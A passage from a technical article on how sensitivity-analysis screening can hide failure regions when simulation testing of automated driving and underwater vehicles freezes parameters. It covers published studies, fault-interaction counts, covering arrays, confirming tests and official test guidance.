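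The range of a parameter can matter as much as the traffic. In another scenario, the driver approaches a slower car, and one parameter sets how many seconds ahead the driver can see. When it ranged from 0 to 15 seconds, some simulated drivers were practically blind and crashed, and the estimated sensitivity indices were too scattered to be reliable even with 2,048 samples. With a range of 10 to 20 seconds, the indices stabilized and the parameter had no influence.

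Hefele wanted to understand a realistic driver, so excluding blind drivers was reasonable. In a failure search, though, changing the range this way would remove the crashes as well as the noise. Hefele also mentions splitting such an analysis into a part with critically short distances and a part without collisions. This would suit a tester better, because unstable indices can indicate that the range includes a border between success and failure.

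### The same sensor in two scenarios

*Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2021) combined a boundary search with sensitivity indices. In its main scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. The search varied five parameters: the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the distance between them, and the range and viewing angle of the car's sensor. It started with 100 scenarios and aimed for a minimum time to collision of 1.5 seconds, a published threshold for a critical encounter. Across three repetitions, 71 to 75 percent of the 100 scenarios the search added came within half a second of that target.

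They then estimated indices for this scenario and for a simpler one, in which the car approaches a traffic jam on a bend:

| | Pedestrian steps out | Traffic jam on a bend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total index of the car's speed | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Total index of the other party's speed | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Total index of the sensor's angle | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Range of the sensor's angle | 45° to 150° | 10° to 25° |
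| Output | Minimum time to collision | Collision or no collision |

The sensor's angle went from negligible to the second most important parameter. The scenario, the range and the output all changed at once, so the table doesn't isolate the cause, but the geometry may explain part of this. On the bend, which has a radius of 50 metres, a forward-facing sensor with an angle of 10° sees a vehicle only within about 9 metres along the road. The distance increases to about 22 metres at 25° and 39 metres at 45°. The narrow sensors may therefore detect the jam too late, and the pedestrian scenario included no sensors that narrow.

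Batsch and colleagues suggest sampling the two sensor parameters less densely in the pedestrian scenario, but they did not repeat the search that way to see what it would miss.

Batsch and colleagues' two analyses of the pedestrian scenario also disagree, so a tester would drop the distance between car and pedestrian based on the first but keep it based on the second. The first attributes none of the variance to the distance and 54.5 percent to the interaction of the two speeds. The second gives the distance a total index of 0.32 and finds almost no interactions. They can't both be right, because an interaction as large as the first analysis finds, added to the 28 percent due to the car's speed alone, would give the car's speed a total index of at least 0.82, not 0.48. The researchers suggest that the distance may somehow represent the interaction between the speeds.

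### A near-zero index and a narrow safe range

Khatun, Litagin and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles*, used sensitivity indices to decide in which order to narrow the ranges of parameters. A car changes lanes on a motorway while another approaches from behind in the target lane. They ran 75,000 simulations with values from recorded German traffic and 90,000 with values spread evenly over chosen ranges. With the squared-difference (Jansen) formula, the largest samples gave these total indices for the time to collision:

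| | Recorded traffic | Evenly spread values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the car changing lanes | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Speed of the car behind | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gap between the cars | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Duration of the lane change | Not available | 0.0001 |

The two speeds swap ranks between the datasets, but their indices are close enough that this hardly matters. The choice of formula matters more. With the same 10,000 samples of evenly spread values, an older formula gives the gap an index of 0.106 instead of 0.0001, so a tester using a cut-off of 0.1 would drop the gap unless they used the older formula.

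Khatun and colleagues kept all four parameters and used simulated collisions to narrow their ranges. Although the gap had almost no measured influence, they cut its range by four fifths, from 0–80 metres to the 64–80 metres they consider safe.

If a tester had frozen the gap at the study's initial value of 65 metres, the search would never have tried the shorter gaps that the study excludes as unsafe. The gap's near-zero index is surprising, because if the time to collision were the gap divided by the closing speed, the total index would be at least 0.25 for evenly spread gaps, whatever the distribution of speeds. The simulation's recorded score must have depended on the gap in some other way, or hardly at all.

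Khatun and colleagues leave checking the safe limits to future work. This matters because a safe range for one parameter may hold only for certain values of the others.

### Parameters that look idle

*An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios* (Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) simulates an automated car turning at an intersection where a pedestrian, a truck and a second car are also moving. The parameters are the pedestrian's delay before crossing, the automated car's starting position and the second car's maximum speed. Simulating all 625,000 scenarios at the chosen step sizes would take 217 days, so the study searched for the most critical encounters with the pedestrian.

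In a first experiment, Schütt and colleagues varied only the delay. When the automated car turned left, the delay had no influence on how critical the encounter was. They draw this conclusion only for the values at which they had fixed the other two parameters, and they kept the delay as one of the two plot axes when they varied all three.

The plots omit the second car's speed because it had almost no visible effect. The paper cautions that this speed may still explain some outliers, and suggests that the second car may have started too close to the intersection to reach different speeds. If so, its speed had little influence because its starting position was fixed. The measures also covered only danger to the pedestrian, not critical encounters with other vehicles. A car's maximum speed may hardly affect the danger to the pedestrian but still determine whether the two cars collide.

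### Changes to the software

A sensitivity ranking also describes only one version of the software. Mullins's vehicle used potential-field navigation, in which targets attract the vehicle and obstacles repel it, and it often got trapped behind barriers. If developers fixed this, barrier positions would probably matter less, and other parameters would account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

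The vehicle studies offer little direct evidence on how far rankings change between versions, but the earlier five-parameter example shows that they can change a lot. In that example, the large failure region along x₅ hides the pocket, and the total index of x₁ for the failure indicator is only 0.006. Fixing only the x₅ fault raises the index to 0.95. A tester who dropped x₁ before the fix and reused the old ranking afterwards would omit one of the three parameters that determine every remaining failure.

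A software update can also make the outcome depend on a parameter that had no effect before. For example, if the new software slows down near parked cars, their positions may begin to matter. A sensitivity ranking made before the update can't show this, however many runs it was based on.

### What the researchers compared

To find out whether screening loses failure regions, researchers would have to compare the regions found with and without the dropped parameters. The studies made other comparisons:

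| Study | Comparison or result |
| --- | --- |
| Mullins | Scaled search and even sampling of the same 18 parameters |
| Lankhorst and colleagues | Predictions from full and reduced sets of features |
| Neelofar and Aleti; Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues | Classifier scores for different sets of features |
| Grosse and colleagues | Critical scenarios found, and diversity of their parameter values |
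| Hefele; Batsch and colleagues | Influence of parameters, with no later search for lost failures |
| Khatun and colleagues | Original and narrowed ranges, with the limits still unverified |

*Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation* (Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a test of freezing. Coppola and colleagues simulated an automatic emergency braking system in a standard European test in which a cyclist crosses in front of a car. The official braking tests fix some conditions, such as the cyclist's speed and the position of an obstacle. The simulations instead varied the speeds of the car and cyclist, the size of the bicycle, the position of the obstacle and the slope of the road. Coppola and colleagues measured each input's influence with PAWN, which compares the whole distribution of the output, not just its variance, when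 that input is fixed and when all inputs vary.

Coppola and colleagues conclude that tests with fixed conditions can miss unsafe conditions even for a moderately complex system. An official test protocol, not a sensitivity ranking, had fixed the conditions they tested, so the result does not show how often screening makes the same mistake. Their own method also starts by fixing any factors that the analyst assumes have no influence. They did not test the factors they fixed this way, and failures that depend on those factors would remain hidden.

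## How many parameters combine in recorded failures

The vehicle studies give little direct evidence of how often screening loses a failure, but fault records give some indirect evidence. In the pocket example, with intervals covering 5 percent of each range, a cut-off of 0.01 kept the responsible parameters if a failure needed one or two of them and dropped them if it needed three or more. Screening would be much safer if failures almost never needed three or more parameters.

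### Counts from software fault records

Starting in 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger recorded software failures. For example, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that occurred when two conditions held: an altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

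Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, went through 194 bug reports for the Mozilla browser and 171 for the Apache web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added 329 error reports from a scientific data system that NASA was developing, and compared them with 15 years of medical device recalls. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, combined these counts with two others, one from network security and one from TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of conditions:

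| Source of failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS | – | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Failures that needed three or more conditions made up 3 percent of failures in medical devices and 7 percent in the NASA system, but 24 to 47 percent in the other four. The TCAS figure is the weakest because researchers had planted those errors, as Kuhn points out in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, but such failures are common enough to matter even without it.

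A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) adds several more data sets, including the MySQL database, and reports that no failure involved more than six variables.

The counts may be low because programs rarely test many variables at once. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74 percent used one variable and 98 percent used at most three, although one used 19. This explanation does not apply to neural networks, which typically combine many inputs in weighted sums instead of branching on a few.

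### Two automatic braking systems

Counts for driving systems are fewer and harder to interpret. In 2021, researchers at Graz University of Technology studied how many parameters it took to cause a crash in tests of two automatic emergency braking systems. The scenarios, as Neelofar and Aleti describe them, had one to three vehicles and up to two pedestrians. At least four parameters had to combine to produce a critical scenario with a high probability of a crash.

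The study analysed scenarios from a search for crashes. Wotawa (2022), in *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions*, explains the genetic search that the Graz group uses. The search simulates a batch of random scenarios and favours those with the shortest time to collision. It then swaps values between scenarios, changes a few at random, and repeats. The analysed scenarios therefore come mostly from parts of the parameter space where the search was already finding near-crashes.

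The Graz result is also not directly comparable with the NIST counts, because NIST counted the conditions needed to trigger a known failure, while the Graz group asked how many parameters had to combine to make a crash likely. A combination of fewer than four parameters might still produce an occasional crash.

Simple geometry may explain part of the result. Suppose a car is x metres from a crossing point and travels at speed v, and a pedestrian is y metres away and walks at speed w. If neither reacts, they meet when

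x/v ≈ y/w.

The number of parameters involved in a failure is not enough to tell whether freezing one of them will hide the failure region. A car 40 metres away at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian 6 metres away at 1.5 metres per second both arrive after four seconds, and changing any of these four parameters enough prevents the collision. But freezing the pedestrian's speed at 3 metres per second would not hide this kind of collision, since the two would still meet if the car started 20 metres away. The pocket involved only three parameters, yet freezing one of them at 0.5 removed every failure.

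Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, compared four ways of testing two prototype braking systems. A 2-way test suite includes every pair of parameter values at least once, and a 3-way suite includes every combination of three. The researchers distinguished five types of crash, and the two rarest show the largest differences:

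| Method | Runs per system | System 1 hits the vehicle ahead | System 2 hits the second pedestrian with its front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-way suite | 978 | 0 | 1 |
| 3-way suite | 21,418 | 2 | 286 |
| Ten random suites | 9,780 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten genetic searches | 9,957 and 9,417 | 5 | 0 |

On the second system, the genetic searches produced almost 4,000 crashes but none of this type. The 3-way suite found 286, and random tests would have found about 130 if they had hit this type at the same rate.

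For the first system, the 3-way suite could have done better only because it was larger. It found one crash with the vehicle ahead per 10,700 runs, about the same rate as random testing, so the result does not show that these crashes depend on exactly three parameters.

The 2-way suite included 42 percent of all three-value combinations, 13 percent of four-value combinations and 4 percent of five-value combinations. If crashes in these systems typically need four particular values, a suite that covers all pairs will include the right combination only by chance. According to Klück and colleagues, how many parameters tests should combine for automated driving "remains an open question".

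### What the counts leave out

The first limitation is that a fault record contains only failures somebody found. Each additional parameter a failure depends on makes it harder to trigger by chance. A program could therefore contain as many six-parameter failures as two-parameter ones, and its fault record would still consist almost entirely of two-parameter failures.

Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that the bugs being found may have been the easier ones. In their 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove simple faults first, so the remaining faults need more conditions to trigger them. The records give mixed support for this. The medical devices were already on the market, yet their failures needed few conditions. Failures of network security products, which were also in use, needed more.

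Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough information to count the conditions. If complicated failures are harder to describe, the other 233 may include a larger share of them. A count can also be too high because the bug report lists settings that had no effect, or too low because it names one function that sets several conditions itself.

The second limitation is that the number of conditions doesn't measure the size of the failure region. "Flow below 2.2 litres per minute" and "flow between 2.19 and 2.20" are each one condition, but the second is much harder to hit. Software options often have a few distinct values, while most parameters of a driving scenario are continuous. Kuhn and colleagues (2004) say that testing all small combinations is effectively exhaustive only if the variables have few possible values and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events.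 Driving and underwater missions usually meet neither requirement, since each manoeuvre changes what the vehicle encounters next.

The counts describe one failure at a time, which is their most serious limitation for screening. Even if every failure needs at most three parameters, different failures may need different ones, and six such failures can involve all 18 parameters of the underwater mission. Kuhn and Reilly saw something similar in the browser, where almost every condition in the bug reports was unique, so a tester who kept only a few of those conditions would have missed most of the failures.

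Screening can also hide failures caused by a single parameter. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the ship. A tester who froze that field at any other value would have missed the failure.

### Checking dropped parameters with a covering array

A covering array can check whether it was safe to drop a group of parameters. Each row is a test and each column a parameter, and for any t columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. For three on/off switches and t = 2, four tests are enough:

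| Test | First switch | Second switch | Third switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | On | On | Off |
| B | On | Off | On |
| C | Off | On | On |
| D | Off | Off | Off |

Covering every combination of values for any three parameters takes far fewer tests than covering every combination of all the parameters, and the difference grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with two values each have 1,024 possible combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination for any three. With four values each, there are more than a million combinations, and 151 tests are enough. In general, the number of tests needed to cover any t parameters grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, for n parameters with v values each. Such a set of tests, called a covering array, only has to include each combination, whereas screening designs such as fractional factorials aim to estimate average effects.

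After mapping the reduced space, the tester could use such an array as follows:

1. Choose several settings of the kept parameters, some near the mapped borders and some in areas that look safe.
2. At each setting, run every row of a covering array over the dropped parameters.
3. Compare each verdict with the map. If one differs, at least one dropped parameter matters, and the tester returns it to the search.

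A tester who has dropped ten of the 18 parameters and tries four values of each can check every three-way combination of those values, at 100 settings of the kept parameters, in 15,100 runs. At one second per run, that takes a little over four hours. At those 100 settings, the runs will reveal any failure that occurs whenever one, two or three dropped parameters take particular values among those tried. They may miss failures at other settings.

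Alternatively, the tester can put all 18 parameters into one array and compare each run's verdict with the map's verdict for the same kept values. By the growth formula, covering all three-way combinations at four values each should take roughly 190 runs, as many as ten Morris trajectories. This also covers failures that depend on both kept and dropped parameters, up to three in total. If failures depend on four, as the Graz study suggests for driving, covering them takes roughly four times as many runs.

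### Regions between the tested values

The guarantee applies only to the values in the array. On the usual four-level grid, no row falls in the pocket, even if the tester runs every combination.

Testers of driving systems often use even coarser values. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes tests of a pedestrian braking system with a machine-learning component. One set of 25 scenarios covers every pair of value classes, with the pedestrian's distance divided into under 25 metres, 25 to 50 metres, and over 50 metres. If a test at 40 metres passes, a failure between 30 and 32 metres can still go unnoticed. Kuhn and colleagues explain that testers who use such classes assume that a system that works at one value in a class works at all the others. Testers who are still looking for the borders between success and failure have little basis for that assumption.

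Finer levels solve the problem but require many more tests. To be sure of hitting any interval that covers 5 percent of a parameter's range, the tester needs about 20 evenly spaced values. Covering every three-way combination of values then takes at least 20³ = 8,000 tests. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the actual number may be two or three times that minimum, or 16,000 to 24,000. About 24,000 random runs have a 95 percent chance of finding the pocket. For narrow regions, the array is therefore certain to hit any region at least as wide as the chosen interval, but it saves few runs.

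The tester can also use the array to choose intervals and then draw random values inside them, as *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes. Suppose the tester divides each range into quarters. When a row selects the quarter containing the pocket for all three parameters, the random values land in the pocket with probability (0.05/0.25)³, or 0.8 percent. Over the 151 rows of a ten-parameter array, the chance is about 2 percent if the combinations occur about equally often, which is no better than for 151 ordinary random runs.

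The survey also describes grouping the sampled scenarios and testing only the centre of each group. This can further reduce the chance of finding a failure, because a sampled scenario inside a narrow failure region may be replaced by a group average outside it.

Covering arrays work best for parameters with a few distinct options, because the array can include every option. In the underwater mission, the only such parameter is the priority order of the survey areas. The other 17 are continuous, so an array will leave gaps between their tested values.

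## When dropping a parameter supports a completeness claim

A covering array or a batch of random runs can expose a parameter that the tester should have kept, but neither can show that a dropped parameter never matters. That takes knowledge of the system. The table ranks what a tester might know about a dropped parameter, from the strongest ground for dropping it to the weakest:

| What the tester knows | What this supports |
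| --- | --- |
| The software and the physics provably do not use the parameter | The map of the reduced space is right for the full space |
| One value of the parameter is always the worst | With the parameter frozen there, the map includes every failure, but may show too many |
| The parameter's largest possible effect is smaller than the safety margin of every pass | Every pass on the map holds for all values of the parameter |
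| Its total index for the failure indicator is small | Freezing it misses little failure volume on average |
| Its average effect on the score is small | The search can start with other parameters |

Any of the first three is enough for a completeness claim, provided that the search of the reduced space is itself complete.

### Parameters that the system does not use

Suppose an underwater vehicle detects obstacles only by sonar, and the simulation has a parameter for the obstacles' colour. Colour affects neither the echo nor the flow of water, and an analysis of the code can show that no calculation uses the parameter. If so, the verdict is the same for every colour, and the tester can drop the parameter without running any simulations.

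The argument has to cover both the software and the physics. The software might never read the water temperature, for example, but temperature changes the speed of sound and therefore the distances the sonar measures. The argument is harder to make for a system with a camera and a neural network, because anything visible changes the network's input.

Proving something about the software requires formal methods, which establish mathematically what a program can and cannot do. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends them as a complement to physical testing. It describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they have many parameters and can react strongly to small changes in input.

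Sometimes a proof shows that a parameter has no effect for only some of its values. For example, an obstacle cannot affect the mission if it always stays beyond the sonar's 100-metre range and out of the vehicle's way. The tester can skip obstacle positions that meet both conditions but must keep the others in the search.

### Freezing a parameter at its worst value

Suppose that some value v* of the dropped parameter satisfies

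g(u, v) ≥ g(u, v*) for every u and every v.

To support a completeness claim, the parameter must be frozen at a value v* that is the worst in every scenario. Any scenario that fails at some other value then also fails at v*, so a complete search with the parameter frozen there misses no failing combination of the other parameters. The score need not be monotone in the parameter, but if it is, v* is at one end of the range.

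If a car at 17 metres per second brakes for a stationary obstacle, each extra tenth of a second of brake delay brings the car 1.7 metres closer to it. The tester can therefore fix the delay at its maximum. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use a similar approach for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, they count an obstacle as detected once the errors in its estimated position and speed are within set limits, and then always assume the largest errors those limits allow.

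The same delay has no fixed worst value when a pedestrian crosses the road. A car that brakes late may pass before the pedestrian steps out, while one that brakes earlier may still be in the pedestrian's path.

Intuition about which value is worst can also be wrong. In one of Mullins's pairs of runs, a shorter transmission window helped the underwater vehicle complete its mission, even though a shorter window sounds harder for the vehicle.

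If a tester freezes several parameters this way, each frozen value must be the worst one regardless of the values the other parameters take. The frozen values may also form a combination that is impossible in practice, such as heavy rain in a tunnel. The map then shows failures that cannot happen, and these can join two separate failure regions into one. Some of the mapped failures will disappear when the tester reruns them with realistic values.

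### Bounding the largest effect

Some parameters have no single worst value but can do only limited harm. For example, a self-parking car that stops between two parked cars may misjudge its own position by up to 0.3 metres in either direction. An error that brings it closer to one car takes it further from the other. But if the error moves the stopping point by at most 0.3 metres, it can reduce the smaller of the two gaps by no more than that.

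In general, suppose that changing the dropped parameters from v₀ can lower the score by at most B. A scenario then passes for all their values if

g(u, v₀) ≥ θ + B.

If the car must stay 0.5 metres from both neighbours, every scenario with a gap of at least 0.8 metres in the reduced simulation is safe for any position error. If the gap is between 0.5 and 0.8 metres, the reduced simulation can't establish whether the scenario is safe, so the tester has to vary the error.

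The condition must hold for every scenario marked as a pass on the map, including those between the runs. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance in the reduced space, a run that scores at least θ + B + Lr ensures that the condition holds for all scenarios within a distance r.

Bounds for several parameters add up. If sixteen dropped parameters can each reduce the margin by up to 0.3 metres, together they can reduce it by up to 4.8 metres, and few scenarios may have that much margin.

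B has to come from a proof, because the largest effect seen in a sample may be far below the true maximum. In the pocket example, the three parameters that cause the failures usually show no effect in 1,000 runs, but they can lower the score by 1. Even the parking bound relies on the car carrying out the same manoeuvre. If a position error makes the software switch to approaching from the other side, the gap may change by much more than 0.3 metres.

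Such bounds are especially hard to prove for systems that use machine learning. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office warns that these systems often change chaotically in response to small variations in input, and that the lack of an underlying theory makes it difficult to interpolate between test points.

### A small effect on failure volume

If the tester can prove none of this, the next best reason to drop a parameter is a small total index for the failure indicator. If air temperature has a small total index, the freezing theorem implies that freezing it at a random value misses little failure volume on average.

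A small index supports a claim about the volume of missed failures, which may be enough for a risk estimate. If the tester samples scenarios as often as they occur on the road, volume equals probability, and the missed failures add little to the total. But they might all occur on wet bends just below freezing, a region that a search at 15 °C would never find. A small index therefore does not show how many regions the missed failures form.

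### A low average effect on the score

A small average effect on the score is the weakest reason to drop a parameter, although many screening studies measure only average effects. A small average effect is a good reason to search the other parameters first, but not to exclude this one permanently.

Werling and colleagues use an invented example to show that a small experiment can easily mislead. In it, four factors might affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle that is partly in the lane. The first experiment changes one factor at a time from a baseline, in 100 runs, and finds no significant effect of the vehicle's orientation. The second tests all 16 combinations of low and high values, in 96 runs, and finds that orientation matters both alone and in combination with the automated car's speed.

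The data came from a known formula, which explains the difference. With low and high values coded as −1 and +1, the part of the formula that involves orientation (x₂), alone or together with speed (x₃), is

−2x₂ − 2x₂x₃ = −2x₂(1 + x₃).

The first experiment tested orientation only at low speed, where this is zero for every orientation. At high speed, turning the vehicle changes the result by 8, which is eight times the standard deviation of the random noise.

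In their framework, Werling and colleagues keep a factor or run more experiments when in doubt. They also keep weak factors that affect several redundant components, and a calculation shows why this can matter. Suppose each of three sensors misses 1 percent of pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect one. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake in 0.030 percent of encounters. Now suppose road spray occurs in 1 percent of encounters and raises each sensor's miss rate to 10 percent, while the overall miss rate stays at 1 percent. Spray alone explains only 0.8 percent of the variance in each sensor's misses, but the car now fails to brake in 0.052 percent of encounters, about three quarters more often.

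### A confirming test

Whatever the ground for dropping the parameters, the tester can check the finished map with new runs:

1. Draw a random scenario in which every parameter varies, including the dropped ones.
2. Simulate it and compare the verdict with the map's verdict for the same kept values.
3. Repeat N times and count the verdicts that differ.

This checks the search and the freezing together. To check only the freezing, the tester reruns each scenario with the dropped parameters at their frozen values, which doubles the number of runs.

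If the verdict differs in a share q of the box, the chance of seeing no difference in N runs is (1 − q)ᴺ. For N = 3,000, this falls to 5 percent at q = 0.1 percent. A tester who sees no differences in 3,000 runs can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the map is wrong in less than about 0.1 percent of the box.

q can be above zero even when no differences are seen. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k failures in n trials, so a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters has an estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,002. For 3,000 runs with no differences, the same formula gives 0.033 percent as the best estimate of q.

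The pocket fits easily within these limits. If the tester froze its three parameters at 0.5, the map would miss every failure but be wrong in only 0.0125 percent of the box. It would pass the test with a probability of about 0.69. The chance of exposing a missed region depends only on its volume:

| Missed region | Share of the box | Chance that 3,000 runs expose it | Runs for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
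| At the limit of the test | 0.1% | 95% | 3,000 |
| The pocket | 0.0125% | 31% | 24,000 |
| Half the range of each of 18 parameters | 0.0004% | 1% | 785,000 |

If one verdict in 3,000 differs, the upper limit rises only to about 0.16 percent. But if that run failed where the map predicted a pass, the tester has found a missed failure, and any claim that the map is complete is false. The next step is to find the parameters responsible, return them to the search and extend the map. A second confirming test needs new scenarios, because the tester has used the old ones to correct the map.

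### Aiming the test at near-failures

Most random scenarios pass or fail by a wide margin, so changing a weak parameter is unlikely to change their verdicts. The tester can expose more errors per run by choosing scenarios that only just pass on the map, but those runs provide less evidence about the rest of the box.

Suppose the narrowest passes fill a tenth of the box, and the tester runs 2,000 of the 3,000 scenarios there and 1,000 in the rest, choosing them at random within each part. If no verdict differs, then at 95 percent confidence:

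- if all the errors are among the narrow passes, they fill less than 0.015 percent of the box
- if they may be anywhere, they fill less than 0.27 percent of the box, compared with 0.1 percent for 3,000 evenly spread runs

Aiming runs near known borders therefore helps if errors cluster there, but it doesn't help find the pocket. When the pocket's three parameters are frozen at 0.5, the runs that pass most narrowly have low x₄, and the pocket is no more common there than elsewhere. The map has a 0.69 probability of passing however the tester divides the 3,000 runs.

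These limits are valid only if the tester chooses the two parts and the number of runs before seeing the results. They do not hold if each run depends on the previous ones, as in Split-and-Doubt, or if the tester stops when the results look good. The safest plan is to use two separate batches of runs, a targeted one to find errors and a random one to support the claim.

### What official guidance requires

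The US Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires a test strategy to outline and justify the focus and scope of testing. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, except those that use reinforcement learning or generative AI. It requires testers to define the operational space and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. If a frozen parameter varies in operation, that rationale must also cover its other values.

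The manual also suggests measuring whether a test dataset contains the same interactions between features as the operational environment. A search with frozen parameters has a gap by this measure, because its data contain no interactions that involve those parameters.

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) gives less demanding, practical advice. For screening in physical experiments, it recommends Plackett–Burman, fractional factorial and definitive screening designs. It defines confidence as the probability of correctly concluding that a factor has no influence, and power as the probability of correctly concluding that it has one. Power is more important for a completeness claim, because low power makes screening more likely to drop parameters that have an influence.

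In the guidebook's example, a test of a system that protects aircraft from missiles needs about 34 runs for 80 percent power to detect an effect twice as large as the standard deviation of the noise. Each such effect then has a 20 percent chance of being missed. If there were six such effects and the misses were independent, the chance of missing at least one would be 74 percent.

The guidebook tells testers to choose the smallest difference in performance that matters in practice and to size the test to detect it. This works for comparing average performance. But near the border of a failure region, an arbitrarily small difference can change whether the system fails, so no fixed difference is small enough to ignore.

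For deterministic simulations, the same guidebook recommends designs that spread runs over the whole space, especially those whose runs remain distinct when some factors turn out not to matter. This property also makes the designs useful for a later search of the reduced space. The guidebook names sensitivity analysis as one possible use of such designs but defers the topic to future editions.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system may face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. It tells testers to identify the most critical factors and interactions, and names RAPT among the tools for finding borders. For simulations with many dimensions, it suggests dividing up the space, making more runs or using principal component analysis, which replaces the parameters with the few combinations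 of them that vary most. But principal component analysis does not measure how the inputs affect failure. If the inputs are independent and have the same spread, it gives no reason to drop any of them.

UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems and describes three types of motorway scenario. According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, its scenario parameters "are selected without further explanation", which they say is also common in research. They tested the effect of the parameter choice by simulating each recorded manoeuvre at ten following distances, with four models of how a driver responds.

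When the vehicle ahead left the lane, scenarios that treated the lane change as instantaneous, instead of including its sideways speed, missed nearly all the failures of two of the models. These models rarely failed, in 21 to 94 of 8,190 runs depending on the model and the pass/fail criterion. For a braking vehicle ahead, a description similar to the regulation's also missed many failures. This is strong evidence that a reasonable-looking description can miss most of the rare failures.

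De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require the choice of parameters to be justified in light of the system, scenario type and pass/fail criterion. They also note that, for safety, measuring recall may be enough, meaning the share of real failures that the simplified scenarios reproduce. Recall suits a completeness claim because false alarms do not cause real failures to be missed.

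### Wording the claim

Suppose a tester screens the 18 parameters of the underwater mission, freezes eight, maps the other ten and sees no differences in 3,000 confirming runs. This claim would be too strong:

> Sensitivity analysis showed that eight parameters have no influence on safety. We searched the remaining ten and found every failure region.

The screening study could show only that it detected no influence, and the second sentence sounds as if it applied to all 18 parameters. The evidence supports a more limited claim:

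> We tested software version 3.1 in simulator version 7 for collisions and entries into the no-go region. We mapped ten parameters over the ranges in Annex A and froze the other eight at the values in Annex B. We then compared the map with 3,000 new scenarios drawn uniformly over the ranges of all 18 parameters, and every verdict matched. With 95 percent confidence, the map is wrong in less than 0.1 percent of this space, but it may miss failure regions smaller than that.

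This limit comes entirely from the 3,000 confirming runs and would be the same if the tester had chosen the eight parameters at random. Screening helped the tester produce a map that could pass the test, but it did not raise the confidence level.

The tester could extend the claim by showing that all eight frozen parameters were unused, frozen at their worst values or too weak to use up the margin. The claim could then cover every failure region wide enough in the ten mapped parameters that the search was certain to hit it, however narrow the region was in the other eight.

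### When to repeat the screening

A ranking describes one system under one set of conditions. Barbedienne and colleagues make the same point about the parts of a simulation, whose influence engineers should assess for the scenarios and ranges that they will use in the decision. A tester should repeat the screening after any of these events:

- **The software changes.** This includes retraining a neural network and repairing a large failure region, which may have hidden a smaller one.
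- **The vehicle changes**, for example with a new sensor or different brakes.
- **The tester widens a range** or adds a new area, type of traffic or season.
- **The requirement changes.** A parameter that never reduced the clearance below 5 metres may reduce it below 8.
- **The simulator becomes more detailed.** De Gelder and Op den Camp give the example of rain, which becomes a scenario parameter once the simulator models it.
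- **A failure occurs where the map shows a pass**, in simulation, in a trial or in service.

The Department of Defense's manual for autonomous systems requires a monitoring plan to identify changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing.

Repeating the study can take less work than doing it the first time. Werling and colleagues record the sensor data from their test-track experiments, together with the true positions of objects, so that they can process the same data again with each new software version. This is enough to test perception software, but software that steers the vehicle changes what the sensors record next, so the tester has to run new simulations. The tester can reuse the old confirming scenarios to look for new faults, but a new 95 percent claim requires scenarios that the developers have not used to improve the software.
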